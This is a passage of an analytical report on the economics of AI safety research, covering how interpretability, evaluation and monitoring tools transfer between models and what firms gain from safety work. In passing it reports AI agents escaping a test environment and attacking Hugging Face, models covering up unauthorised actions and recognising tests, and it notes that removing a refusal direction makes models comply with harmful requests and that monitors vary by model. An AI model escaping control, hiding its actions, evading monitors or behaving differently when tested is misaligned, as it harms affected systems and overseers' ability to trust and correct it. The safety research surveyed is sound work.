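However, a low average error could hide the features that matter most for safety. *Gemma Scope* suggests that chat training mainly changes the strength of old features, but also adds some new ones that have little effect on predicting the next word. Companies teach models to refuse dangerous requests during chat training, so a safety researcher may be looking for these new features. They are also not easy to identify. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) explains that the penalty on active latents can make a feature look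 unique to the chat model when the base model has it too, and proposes a check for this.

Moving an SAE to a larger model in the same family works less well. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, learned a simple linear map between the activations of two models and used it to convert the SAE's weights. Without more training, the converted SAEs were better than random but clearly worse than ones trained on the larger model. They were more useful as a starting point for training. With two very small models, starting from the converted SAE took 30% to 50% less computing to reach a high standard, even after counting the computing used to learn the map. For small dictionaries, though, learning the map took more computing than it saved.

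*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) trained a single dictionary on four models from several companies at once, including a Llama, a Qwen and a Gemma. The dictionary captured 96.6% as much of the variation in the activations as separate SAEs did. The researchers then froze it and attached models it had not been trained on. On one of these, a Qwen model with a different internal design, the dictionary reached 97% of the performance of that model's own SAE.

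To attach a new model, Ognev and colleagues still had to train an encoder and a decoder for it, which make up nearly all of an ordinary SAE. The shared dictionary therefore mainly saves the work of labelling latents, not fitting them. Even that saving is incomplete, because only 17% to 30% of latents, depending on the labelling method, had a description clear enough to test on the other models. The same latent also played partly different roles in different models, with correlations of about 0.5 between the scores for its role in each. The four original models all had around a billion parameters, far fewer than frontier models.

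*SAEVerbalizer* (2026) describes a language model that explains SAE features in words, which is another way to reduce labelling work. The researchers built it for a 27-billion-parameter model, then used small adapters to apply it to models of 1 billion and 4 billion parameters without writing new example explanations. For one of the two smaller models, a version built for that model worked better than the adapted one.

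### Tools that move well and save little

A refusal direction is a much simpler interpretability tool than an SAE. It is the difference between a model's average activation on harmful requests and its average on harmless ones. Adding it to the activations makes the model refuse harmless requests, and removing it makes the model comply with harmful ones. *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such directions carry over between 11 models from five families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. For each pair, the researchers gave both models the same unlabelled prompts, fitted a linear map between their activations, and used the map to transfer the direction from one model to the other.

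They measured recovery, the transferred tool's effect as a percentage of the effect of a tool built on the receiving model. They also tested a direction that picks out correct answers, using school science questions (ARC) and questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA).

| Tool | Recovery with a map fitted on ordinary questions | Recovery after adding unlabelled prompts from the tool's own area |
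|---|---|---|
| Refusal direction | 54% | 102% |
| Correctness direction, ARC | 16% | 88% |
| Correctness direction, TruthfulQA | 77% | 98% |

A map between two models' activations that was fitted only on maths problems recovered 2% of the refusal effect. Armstrong and colleagues proved that if the activations correspond linearly on the data used to fit the map, the expected error comes only from the part of the tool that those data fail to cover. The choice of prompts therefore matters a lot, which could explain why earlier attempts at transfer gave mixed results. Refitting can also take very little data. On average, 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts were enough to transfer the refusal direction fully, although one draw of prompts recovered only 44%.

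But a tool that transfers well may still save little work. Building a refusal direction in the receiving model from the same 32 prompts recovered 97%, so transferring one saved no labelling. The transferred ARC direction was worth about 25 labelled questions. These tools have a low r, but their F is also low once the method is known, so a developer who has to rebuild one loses little. Sharing the discovery that such directions exist was more valuable than sharing the directions themselves.

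Armstrong and colleagues did not test SAE features. Their method also needs access to a model's activations, which companies that sell a model over the internet do not normally provide. Even if the inventor shares the method freely, only a closed model's owner, or someone the owner gives access to the activations, can refit it to that model.

### How one test runs on many models

Evaluation tooling mostly avoids this problem because it looks at a model's output. In Inspect, the toolkit from the UK AI Security Institute, a test (or "task") combines three things:

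- a dataset of questions or problems
- a solver, which is the procedure for putting each one to the model, perhaps over several turns or with other software to hand
- a scorer, which grades the result

The user chooses the model separately from the task, when starting the run. The UK AI Security Institute's guide shows how to run one script, containing a version of the ARC test, on models from several providers. The user typically has to install a small package and supply an access key for each provider, but the dataset, solver and scorer stay the same. A person who writes a new test can also reuse parts of an old one.

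This is close to the first column of the opening example, because the test doesn't have to be rebuilt, though someone still has to pay to run the model.

The same script can still give misleading comparisons. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared model rankings on 14 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) with those from HELM, another evaluation project. The researchers discarded four benchmarks because formatting affected the results. On the other ten, the rankings agreed fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.74, though only three models appeared in both.

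Some tests also need adjusting for each model. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) built a tool that works with any Inspect test and measures how well models recognise when they are being tested. They show a model a conversation transcript and ask whether it came from a test or from real use. Earlier researchers had asked every model the same five questions. Li and colleagues instead searched a list of 20 questions for the combination that worked best for each model, and no question was in the best combination for all six models they compared. Using one fixed set understated some models' ability by up to 0.08, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Anyone using the tool has to repeat the search for each new model, which is a small amount of extra work.

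### Why tests go out of date

A test also loses value when the best models all get about the same score. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call this saturation and measured it in 60 text benchmarks. Their index is

S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

Here s₁ and s₅ are the scores of the best and fifth-best models, and SE is the uncertainty in the difference between them. An index near 1 means the test can no longer distinguish the top five models. If the best model scores 90% and the fifth 88% on a test with 400 questions, the index is 0.96.

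By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated (an index of at least 0.7). The share was 42.9% among benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% among those more than five years old. That trend was not statistically significant by itself, but age was one of the two most consistent predictors of saturation when Akhtar and colleagues analysed all the factors together. Many tests evidently saturate within two years, though some older ones still work.

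The other consistent predictor was size. Larger tests held up better, partly because of how the index is calculated. With the same scores of 90% and 88%, a test with 10,000 questions would have an index of 0.82 instead of 0.96, because the uncertainty is smaller. Tests written by experts also seemed to last longer than crowdsourced ones of similar age.

Saturation looks much rarer if a test counts as saturated only when it can't separate the best model from an average one. By that looser standard, four of the 56 benchmarks in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* were saturated. A company choosing between leading models needs the stricter standard, but a test for a dangerous ability may stay useful until most models pass it. Akhtar and colleagues mainly studied tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding, so their saturation rates may not hold for safety tests.

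If developers train their models towards a popular test, each extra user makes it a little less informative for the others, so the test is partly rival and not a pure public good. Akhtar and colleagues found little sign of this. After adjusting for a benchmark's age, neither its citations nor its appearances in companies' reports were significantly related to saturation. Keeping the questions private made no clear difference either, though only four of the 60 benchmarks were private.

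Models can also recognise a test and behave differently during it. Li and colleagues measured how well 12 models could recognise tests in a set of 746 records, 413 of which came from tests. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each of the three closed families scored highest in its family. Google's score rose from 0.76 to 0.87 in one generation. Companies have since released successors to those models, which include Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

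Li and colleagues got these scores by asking models directly, and a model might not think about the question unprompted. But *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that test prompts could be separated from real-use prompts using only the models' activations, with a score above 0.7 for all six models.

It is less clear how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. It also describes an experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to act differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its activations so that it acted as it would with real users. Even if recognising a test rarely changes what a model does, it can make the result hard to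 trust. One outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the test.

Hua and colleagues' remedy requires access to the model's internals, and someone would have to find the right adjustment for each model. Tests that need this kind of correction would lose some of the portability that makes Inspect useful.

When a test stops being useful, somebody has to pay to write a new one. Suppose that a test costs 10 to write and ten developers need it. Sharing one test instead of writing ten saves them 90 in total. That is 18 a year if the test lasts five years, and 90 a year if it lasts only one. Sharing is therefore more valuable when tests stop being useful quickly, but a single grant for a test also stops helping sooner.

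### Monitoring systems

Some parts of oversight infrastructure carry over between models better than others. Logging software works much the same way for any model, and so do the rules for who reviews a case and who can shut an agent down, so a company can keep most of them when it changes its model.

The part that decides what counts as suspicious depends more on the model. OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents reads their written reasoning, which helps only if a model writes its reasoning down and the text reflects what it is doing. Li and colleagues collected evidence of how much models vary in what they write down. Apollo Research found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned being tested in up to a third of the runs in which it schemed, while models that do not reason in writing mentioned it less than 1% of the time. The models that rarely mentioned being tested did not clearly behave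 as if they were unaware of it. A monitor that searched for such remarks would work much better on some models than on others.

The same model can also change as its developer trains it. Anthropic reported that the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked on being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training. A company that had set its monitor's alarm level early in training would have had to set it again.

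Monitors that read activations need even more work to move to another model. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* tries to detect when a model is becoming harmful during further training. The researchers fitted a separate predictor for each model, using 100 to 160 copies saved at different points in training. The fitting took almost no time, but somebody has to produce those copies and measure how harmful each one is.

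These examples show which parts depend on the model, but not how much work it takes to move a whole monitoring system from one company to another. The system's portability is close to Inspect's if most of that work is in the logging and review procedures, and closer to an SAE's if most of it is in tuning the detector.

### Ranking the tools

| Rank by generality | What carries over | What each new model requires | How soon it goes out of date |
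|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Evaluation tooling | The framework, the tests and the scoring | Computing to run the tests, and sometimes new settings | Frameworks slowly, and many test sets within two years |
| 2. Oversight infrastructure | Logging, storage and review procedures | A new check of the detector, and perhaps new training data for it | Logging slowly, and detectors when the model changes |
| 3. Interpretability | The method, the code and some labels | A new fit, with access to the model's internals | Fitted results usually with the next model generation |

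Evaluation tools probably transfer best between models, because anyone who can send a model questions can run the same test on it. It is less clear whether monitoring systems or interpretability tools come second, since nobody has measured how much it takes to move a full monitoring system, and the simplest interpretability tools need only a few dozen prompts to refit to a new model.

Interpretability would rank higher if the comparison covered only methods and code, which other researchers can apply to any model they have access to. But methods also go out of date. The Google DeepMind team that released the largest of these SAE collections wrote in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that it had made basic research on such tools a lower priority.

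## What does a firm itself gain from safety research?

A firm has to keep refitting or replacing its safety tools as models change, and it will keep paying for this only if it benefits. In the worked example that began with a single safety tool, the firm's only gain was avoiding damage it would have had to pay for. Real AI companies can also gain in other ways, and some of these gains are large enough to justify a project even if every rival copies it.

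### How safety work can pay

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) groups the commercial incentives for safety research into usefulness, reputation and regulation. Usefulness is the simplest of the three. For instance, a company can sell a model that handles unusual inputs for higher-stakes work such as driving or surgery.

A reputation for responsible practices can help a company hire. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says many of its recruits joined because of a responsible practice it was known for. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few people do. Customers sometimes have the same effect.

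The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes this account in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that applicants may mention a responsible practice to look like a good fit. Rivals would then overestimate how much recruits care. If rivals do copy the practice, Anthropic loses some of its hiring advantage just as the practice starts to benefit more people.

A company benefits from safety research that it needs to comply with regulation. When Delaney and colleagues wrote, the EU's AI Act had introduced safety evaluations for some general-purpose models, and a US executive order required developers to share test results for the most advanced models with the government. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so research done only to comply with it no longer brings that benefit.

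Safety research can also prevent expensive incidents. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of their isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Protos' *OpenAI eyes security firm purchase amid office bugging scandal*. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that OpenAI staff spent part of the summer scrambling to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. A tool that prevented such a breach would save OpenAI this work, but OpenAI would have less reason to consider the damage to Hugging Face when deciding whether to invest in the tool.

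Finally, a firm can sell safety tools or testing to others. This is the only one of these gains that grows directly as more developers use the tool.

Companies can also have non-commercial reasons to spend on safety. Delaney and colleagues left the values of staff and leaders out of their analysis, although concern about large-scale risks was an important motive in the founding of all three companies they studied. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that in late 2026 Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks and began moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, which he considered substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

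This could be a sacrifice, an attempt to avoid a costly accident later, or both. Much of the work protects only Anthropic. For example, the company fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems and built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models.

### What three labs published from 2022 to 2024

Delaney and colleagues searched a preprint server and the websites of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI for papers on safe AI development published between January 2022 and July 2024. They found 80 that were strongly associated with one of the three companies. They assigned each paper to the category that fitted it best, then considered what a company could gain from that kind of research.

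| Approach | Papers | Share | What a company could gain | What could put it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback (better ways to train models on people's judgements) | 31 | 39% | More helpful products, often quickly | Some methods need years of research |
| Mechanistic interpretability (explaining a model from its internal computations) | 19 | 24% | Technical recruits, and insight into how to build better models | Most customers don't notice it, and it could bring stricter rules sooner |
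| Robustness (coping with unusual or hostile inputs) | 10 | 13% | Sales in high-stakes fields | Sometimes lower peak performance |
| Safety evaluations (testing for dangerous properties) | 9 | 11% | Evidence to show regulators and the public | Embarrassment if a model fails |
| Power-seeking tendencies (detecting and reducing attempts to gain power or resources) | 3 | 4% | Less liability for serious accidents | Less useful agents |
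| Honest AI (making models report what they believe) | 3 | 4% | More reliable products | Some methods are still very theoretical |
| Safety by design (building AI in a fundamentally safer way) | 2 | 3% | Little in the near future | Long odds, and possibly less capable systems |
| Unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge) | 2 | 3% | Help with privacy law and safety claims | Little improvement in the product |
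| Model organisms of misalignment (building models that misbehave, to study them) | 1 | 1% | Little | Bad publicity, new regulation and legal liability |
| Multi-agent safety (preventing harm from AI systems interacting) | 0 | 0% | Agents that work together well | Less pressure, because blame for failures is unclear |
| Controlling untrusted AIs (limiting the damage a model can do even if it works against its developer) | 0 | 0% | Wider use of models that it cannot fully trust | Awkward publicity |

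The pattern broadly fits the incentives. The largest category is the one that most clearly improves products, and most of the categories with few papers offer little immediate gain. Interpretability fits less well, since its commercial benefits are indirect. Anthropic wrote about two-thirds of the interpretability papers (12 of 17 in the study's text, though its table lists 19), and Delaney and colleagues wondered whether the high share reflected that company's values and history more than incentives in general.

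The researchers counted the papers but relied on their own judgement about the companies' incentives. They did not ask the companies why they chose their projects. The counts also don't measure spending, because a small experiment and a year's work by a large team each count as one paper.

The counts also exclude unpublished work. Companies may keep robustness research private to prevent attackers from learning from it, so they probably do more of it than the count shows. The count of zero for multi-agent safety understates Google DeepMind's interest, because the company had developed a set of tests for cooperation between agents that fell outside the search criteria.

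One incentive in the study concerns the quality of safety research rather than the amount. A company may prefer to develop safety evaluations itself so that it can influence what regulators require. Some of that influence could be helpful, because the company knows technical details that outsiders don't. But the company also gains from a test that looks rigorous and is easy to pass, so its private return could be high even if the test does little for anyone's safety.

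### How the predictions have held up

Delaney and colleagues expected AI companies to continue neglecting model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design. They thought control, honesty, power-seeking and unlearning would get somewhat more attention. Testing these forecasts properly would require a new count of papers, but more recent work gives a rough idea of how accurate they were.

Researchers still use model organisms. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's activation-reading tool on a model that had been made misaligned on purpose. But Delaney and colleagues had written that Anthropic might continue such research even against the usual incentives, so this example is weak evidence about whether other companies find it worthwhile.

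The multi-agent prediction looks weaker. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to feel less pressure because nobody would know whose system to blame when several interacted badly. But OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes tests of whether the company's agents carry out unauthorised requests from other agents. And when all the agents belong to one company, as they did to OpenAI in the Hugging Face attack, it is fairly clear whom to blame. Their reasoning may still hold for failures that involve several companies' agents.

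Safety by design is harder to check, but by 2024 a UK government agency had already committed £59 million to one version of it. That version aims to prove mathematically that a system's risk is below a set level.

The forecasts of growth have been more accurate. OpenAI now tests whether its models mislead users about obstacles they could not overcome, and whether agents get around explicit refusals or attack systems outside their task. In November 2026 it also arranged for Apollo Research to examine whether its models could covertly work against the company and whether its safeguards would detect this. That is close to what Delaney and colleagues called control. It is less clear whether unlearning has grown.

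OpenAI's tests cover agents that companies now use for real work, and some of the failures they test for have already happened. This suggests that a company gains more from a type of safety research once the problem affects its own products. The incentive is weaker for research meant to be ready before then.

### Human feedback

The clearest case of safety research that also improved products is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Researchers first developed it as a safety technique, because it's hard to write down exactly what people want from an AI system but often easy for them to say which of two answers is better. It usually works like this:

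1. The model writes two answers, A and B, to the same request, and a person chooses the better one. The developer collects many such choices.
2. The developer trains a second model to give each answer a score, s, that predicts the choices. The predicted chance that a person prefers A is 1/(1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)). If A scores two points more than B, the chance is about 88%.
3. The developer trains the original model to write answers with high scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. The penalty makes it harder for the model to exploit mistakes in the scoring.

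Before this training, a language model only continues text, so it may respond to a question with more questions of the same kind. Afterwards it is much more likely to do what the user meant, which Delaney and colleagues considered the largest commercial benefit of the training. The training also makes chatbots less likely to be offensive or to explain how to commit crimes, which helps with reputation and regulation.

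The method is a general-purpose safety tool, since any developer can apply it to its own language model. Companies still invested in it because each company's gains from improving its own product justified the cost. In Bresnahan's formula, V(A), the invention's value to its owner without any further uses, was high.

But the method depends on people being able to judge the answers, which gets harder as models take on work that their raters don't fully understand. One proposed solution is debate, in which two copies of a model criticise each other's arguments and a person decides which is right. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to favour techniques they could already use over speculative ones like debate, even though both kinds belong to the category with the most papers.

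### Is a better product a safer one?

If a company improves a model's answers so that people prefer them, it can sell more of them and may also describe the improvement as progress in safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined whether tests of such progress measure anything other than general ability.

They took the scores of 26 chat models on standard capability tests in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put every test on the same scale and found the weighted combination of scores that varied most between models. This combination, which explained 70.8% of the variation, gave each model a single capabilities score. They then measured how closely the models' ranking by this score matched their ranking on each safety test. A correlation of 100% would mean identical rankings.

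| Test of alignment with human preferences | Correlation with capabilities | Correlation with computing power used in training |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (a language model grades answers in 80 conversations) | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot Arena (users vote between two anonymous models) | 62.1% | 61.5% |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other, and Ren and colleagues regarded anything below 40% as low. They concluded that a lab could raise its score on these alignment tests without advancing safety, for instance by training a larger model. They call it "safetywashing" to present such gains as safety progress.

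The comparison with 67.5% slightly overstates the similarity, because a combined score normally correlates more strongly with each test than the tests do with one another. This combined score explains 70.8% of the variation, so its typical correlation with a capability test should be roughly 84%, the square root of 0.708. Compared with 84%, MT-Bench still looks much like a capability test, while Chatbot Arena looks less like one.

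Human feedback could also still make a model safer despite these correlations, because they compare different models rather than the same model with and without the training. MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena mainly measure whether answers are helpful, so a model could become much better at refusing dangerous requests without scoring higher on either.

Ren and colleagues also discuss the argument that alignment research has turned into "business alignment", which satisfies customers' preferences about tasks such as writing code and summarising documents. They list this among several intuitive arguments that they consider unreliable without measurement. If this argument is right, the research earns the company a high return because customers pay for useful models, but it could reduce harm a lot, a little, or even increase it. A more capable model makes fewer accidental mistakes but can do more damage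 when somebody misuses it. A large budget for human feedback is therefore weak evidence that a company invests enough in safety.

### The case that private returns are enough

An optimist could argue that customers are starting to pay for safety itself. Businesses that hand work to AI agents lose money when the agents fail, and some of them already want to examine how the models work internally. In *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability* (2026), a Risk.net podcast by Cesa and Cardona Castellanos, two Barclays analysts discuss their method for using interpretability to monitor AI. Barclays is a bank, not an AI lab, so this is some evidence of demand from users.

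Investors also expect to make money from interpretability. Goodfire, a start-up that develops tools to explain and debug AI models, announced in February 2026 that it had raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. Later that year, an OpenAI executive proposed buying it for more than $5 billion, or working with it in some other way, according to a report from The Information relayed by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*. There was reportedly no sale because Goodfire's managers thought the company could be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and had several AI developers as customers.

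An independent seller can charge rival labs for the same general-purpose tool. If it collected the full amount each lab was willing to pay, it would take into account the benefit to all of their models, and the spillover gap would close without government help.

The harm gap would remain. In the worked example, the developers together would pay for only 20% of the tool's benefit, so even a perfect seller would spend only $19 million, far below the best level of $99 million. A real seller would also struggle because, as Arrow pointed out, buyers find it hard to judge a method before they know how it works.

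A valuation also reflects what investors hope a company will earn, not what customers now pay. Revenue would be better evidence, but figures for interpretability start-ups are hard to find. Anthropic also invested in Goodfire, but put in only $1 million in 2025. OpenAI held talks with Goodfire while investigating its own security breaches, and Protos reported that OpenAI later discussed buying Trail of Bits, a security auditor. Both suggest that demand can rise sharply after something goes wrong, but they are weaker evidence of whether companies would have paid to prevent it.

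In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations: Goodfire, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce. Goodfire is placing interpretability researchers inside OpenAI to monitor training and investigate unexpected behaviour. This gives Goodfire access to the internals of closed models, which an outside seller needs to refit its tools to those models.

The work is still small. Apollo, for example, is sending six people for four months, about two person-years. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz traced the arrangement to a pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who was responding to a similar promise from Anthropic. Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements but argued that they fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. Competition over reputation can lead companies to seek outside testing, but a company that volunteers for it can also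 decide how much to accept.

Outside testers also have an incentive problem. Delaney and colleagues compared them with financial auditors, who have sometimes been too lenient with the companies that pay them. If AI companies prefer testers with easier tests, a growing market could reward lenient testing. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI offers some protection, because OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

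China offers a rough comparison, because charities there fund much less of this work. According to the newsletter ChinaTalk, independent AI safety in China has "basically no money", and the largest institutions that work on safety are run or backed by the government and mainly do other things. Some Chinese companies now sell "safety as a service" to try to make it profitable. If private demand were strong enough to support a broad research field, we might see one in China, but ChinaTalk describes AI safety there as more of a hobby than a career. This evidence is only suggestive, since low demand could also reflect Chinese regulation or the work that AI companies do in-house.

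### Which research private returns encourage

Even if private returns are large in total, they may encourage the wrong mix of research. Suppose a lab can choose between two $10 million projects. One makes its current product more reliable, while the other might make much more capable models safer in future. The lab discounts later income by 20% a year, and society discounts later benefits by 5%.

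| | Reliability project | Long-term project |
|---|---|---|
| Gain to the lab ($ million) | 15 after one year | 20 after five years |
| Gain to everyone else ($ million) | 10 after one year | 100 after five years |
| Value today to the lab | 12.5 | 8.0 |
| Value today to society, including the lab | 23.8 | 94.0 |

The lab funds the reliability project and rejects the long-term one, which would cost more than it is worth to the lab. If customers begin to care twice as much about reliability, the reliability project becomes worth 25 to the lab, but the long-term project is still worth only 8. Total safety spending might rise without helping the project that society needs more. If both projects need the same researchers, the lab becomes even less likely to fund the long-term one.

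The lab's choice in this invented example depends heavily on how impatient it is. If it discounted future gains by 5%, the long-term project would be worth 15.7 to it and the reliability project 14.3, so it would choose the long-term project even if it ignored everyone else's gain. Patient owners can therefore solve part of the problem.

The Delaney study is consistent with this argument but doesn't prove it. Companies had published little on safety by design and plenty on human feedback, but some long-term ideas attract few researchers because they are unlikely to work. A company that cared only about the public might avoid those ideas too.

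### Why Anthropic's interpretability team changed course

In December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team announced that over the previous year it had shifted towards research with quicker results, for reasons of safety rather than sales. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that the team had long tried to understand neural networks fully, by breaking them down into parts and working out how the parts interact. It now concentrates on work that it expects to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, but continues some basic research on how models think and on how training in one situation affects their behaviour in others.

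Lindsey's first reason was that reading what a model writes may no longer be enough to catch problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. This makes monitors that read a model's activations more urgent.

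Real incidents have also created work for the team. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up unauthorised actions. To find out why, investigators often need to know what the model was "thinking", and interpretability can help. Lindsey also wrote that it had proved difficult to explain a model's mechanisms completely, but that tools for translating its internal activity into text were improving. Such tools now support monitors that Anthropic uses in production, although the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

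Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier, moving from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models to solving problems directly and checking progress with experiments (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*). Under the older approach, different teams had got different results when they mapped the same model, and attempts to use the maps for practical tasks such as lie detection had generally done no better than simpler methods, according to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*.

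A shift towards quick results is not by itself evidence that commercial pressure is distorting research. If the next dollar spent on completely explaining a model would achieve less than a dollar spent on a monitor, moving the money is right for society as well. The shift might also produce tools that are more widely usable, since other developers can adapt a method for reading activations to their own models.

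The risk is that both companies now put less effort into the long-term approach, which could still matter. Universities could take on some of that work. Delaney and colleagues thought they were well suited to interpretability because researchers there can improve the techniques without access to the largest models and can publish what they find.

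## How much safety research reaches other firms?

Companies publish some of their safety research, and competitors can use what they publish. Measuring the spillover from a safety tool would require knowing who uses it outside the firm that paid for it, how much it is worth to them, and what they give in return.

Suppose a rival adopts a lab's free monitoring tool. This saves the rival $3 million of engineering work but costs it $1 million in refitting, and the rival sends back improvements worth $500,000. Subtracting the last two amounts from the first gives a knowledge spillover to the rival of $1.5 million. Download counts would not measure any of these amounts. Most of the available evidence likewise shows that people use a tool or cite a paper, but not what they gain.

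### Tracing papers into patents and code

*The Impact of Responsible AI Research on Innovation and Development* (Septiandri, Constantinides and Quercia, 2024) traces academic papers to US patents and code repositories (online folders where programmers share software). The researchers began with 174,705 papers from 2015 to 2022, mostly from leading computer-science conferences and journals. They used a language model to compare each paper's abstract with 25 keywords on topics such as fairness and privacy, many of them from a NIST framework for managing AI risk. They kept the closest-matching 1%, or 1,747 papers. Because the cut-off determined that total, it doesn't show how much responsible-AI research exists.

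They then searched the reference lists of US patents for the papers' titles and authors, and used a website that links papers to their code.

| Topic | Papers | Cited in a US patent | Linked to a code repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 557 | 27 (4.8%) | 264 (47.4%) |
| Privacy | 538 | 40 (7.4%) | 283 (52.6%) |
| Accountability | 318 | 9 (2.8%) | 132 (41.5%) |
| Explainability | 219 | 12 (5.5%) | 121 (55.3%) |
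| Sustainability | 115 | 9 (7.8%) | 60 (52.2%) |
| All topics | 1,747 | 97 (5.6%) | 860 (49.2%) |

A few papers had most of the influence. The 5.6% that reached patents received 37% of all the academic citations.

Papers typically reached a repository within about a year, though some on fairness and accountability took more than five years. For patents, Septiandri and colleagues reported an average delay of more than eight years. That figure must be an extrapolation, since no paper was more than eight years old when the data ended. Patents are also slow to issue, usually taking 24 to 30 months from filing to grant.

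Universities produced most of this work. Google and Microsoft were the only companies among the 20 institutions with the most papers in patents and repositories. The National University of Singapore had the most papers in repositories (16), and Cornell had the most in patents (5). The study therefore shows more about what firms and programmers take from universities than about what firms take from each other.

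The repository figures also overstate how widely the research is used. The typical paper had one repository, which may simply be the authors' own code. Septiandri and colleagues also raised the share by adding 57,754 papers to their initial collection because those papers had public code. They concluded that responsible-AI papers reach patents or repositories less often than computer-vision papers, 16.9% of which did. That can be true only for patents, if at all, because their own table shows about half of the responsible-AI papers in repositories.

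A patent citation is weak evidence of use, because an inventor may cite a paper as background or to explain how the invention differs from earlier work. Septiandri and colleagues considered sorting citations by purpose but gave up because they could not do it reliably.

The study covers only part of AI safety. It dropped "robustness" as a keyword because the term was too generic, and it excluded benchmarks, which are a large part of evaluation tooling. It included sustainability, which mostly concerns AI's energy use. The data end in 2022, just as large language models were becoming popular products.

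*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that between 2020 and March 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received far more citations for safety and reliability research than leading universities did. Other researchers evidently read the labs' work, but citations don't show whether a competitor made its models safer as a result.

### Inspect

Users' accounts are better evidence of a tool's value. The UK government released Inspect in May 2024, and its developers called the release an effort to "contribute back" to the open-source AI community, according to Interoperable Europe, a European Commission website. Apollo Research tried Inspect for three months before retiring its own software. Apollo expected the switch to take weeks of work and leave it with less control over the design. It also expected to gain features that would have taken months to build, such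 as secure environments for testing agents. It decided that the switch would be worth the effort.

METR's *Vivaria* page describes a similar move. Vivaria was METR's own evaluation tool and was free for others to use, but METR began moving its work to Inspect and advised new projects to use Inspect too.

Somebody still has to maintain a shared tool. In *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository*, Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025) described eight months of maintaining Inspect's companion test collection, which then contained more than 70 tests contributed by volunteers. They had to organise the contributors in groups and check that each test gave reproducible results.

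Apollo expected to save months of work by spending weeks, which suggests a real gain, although it gave no amount in money. Apollo also planned to contribute improvements to Inspect, and METR has contributed code. Inspect's history shows that sharing a tool can save other organisations money, but a government paid for it, so it doesn't show that a company would have built it for them.

One beneficiary is a frontier lab. UK AISI lists Anthropic's auditing tool Petri among the software that other organisations have built on Inspect.

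### Petri

In Petri, an "auditor" model invents situations and plays them out with the model under test, and a "judge" model scores the resulting conversations. Anthropic used auditing agents of this kind on its own models before it released Petri in October 2025. It included 111 starting instructions with the release and demonstrated the tool on 14 models. The UK AI Security Institute had already used an early copy to build tests for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

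Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios in January. In May, Anthropic transferred Petri's development to the nonprofit Meridian Labs (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). Meridian's founder, JJ Allaire, had created Inspect, another public tool, at the UK institute, and that expertise now supports Petri too.

Researchers have since used Petri in several ways:

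- *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) describes a test of whether Petri's scores can show which of two models is safer when nobody has a list of correct answers. At least one of its 38 default scores passed, while some others failed.
- In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026), the researchers added a step in which the model under test describes itself before the auditor plans its questions.
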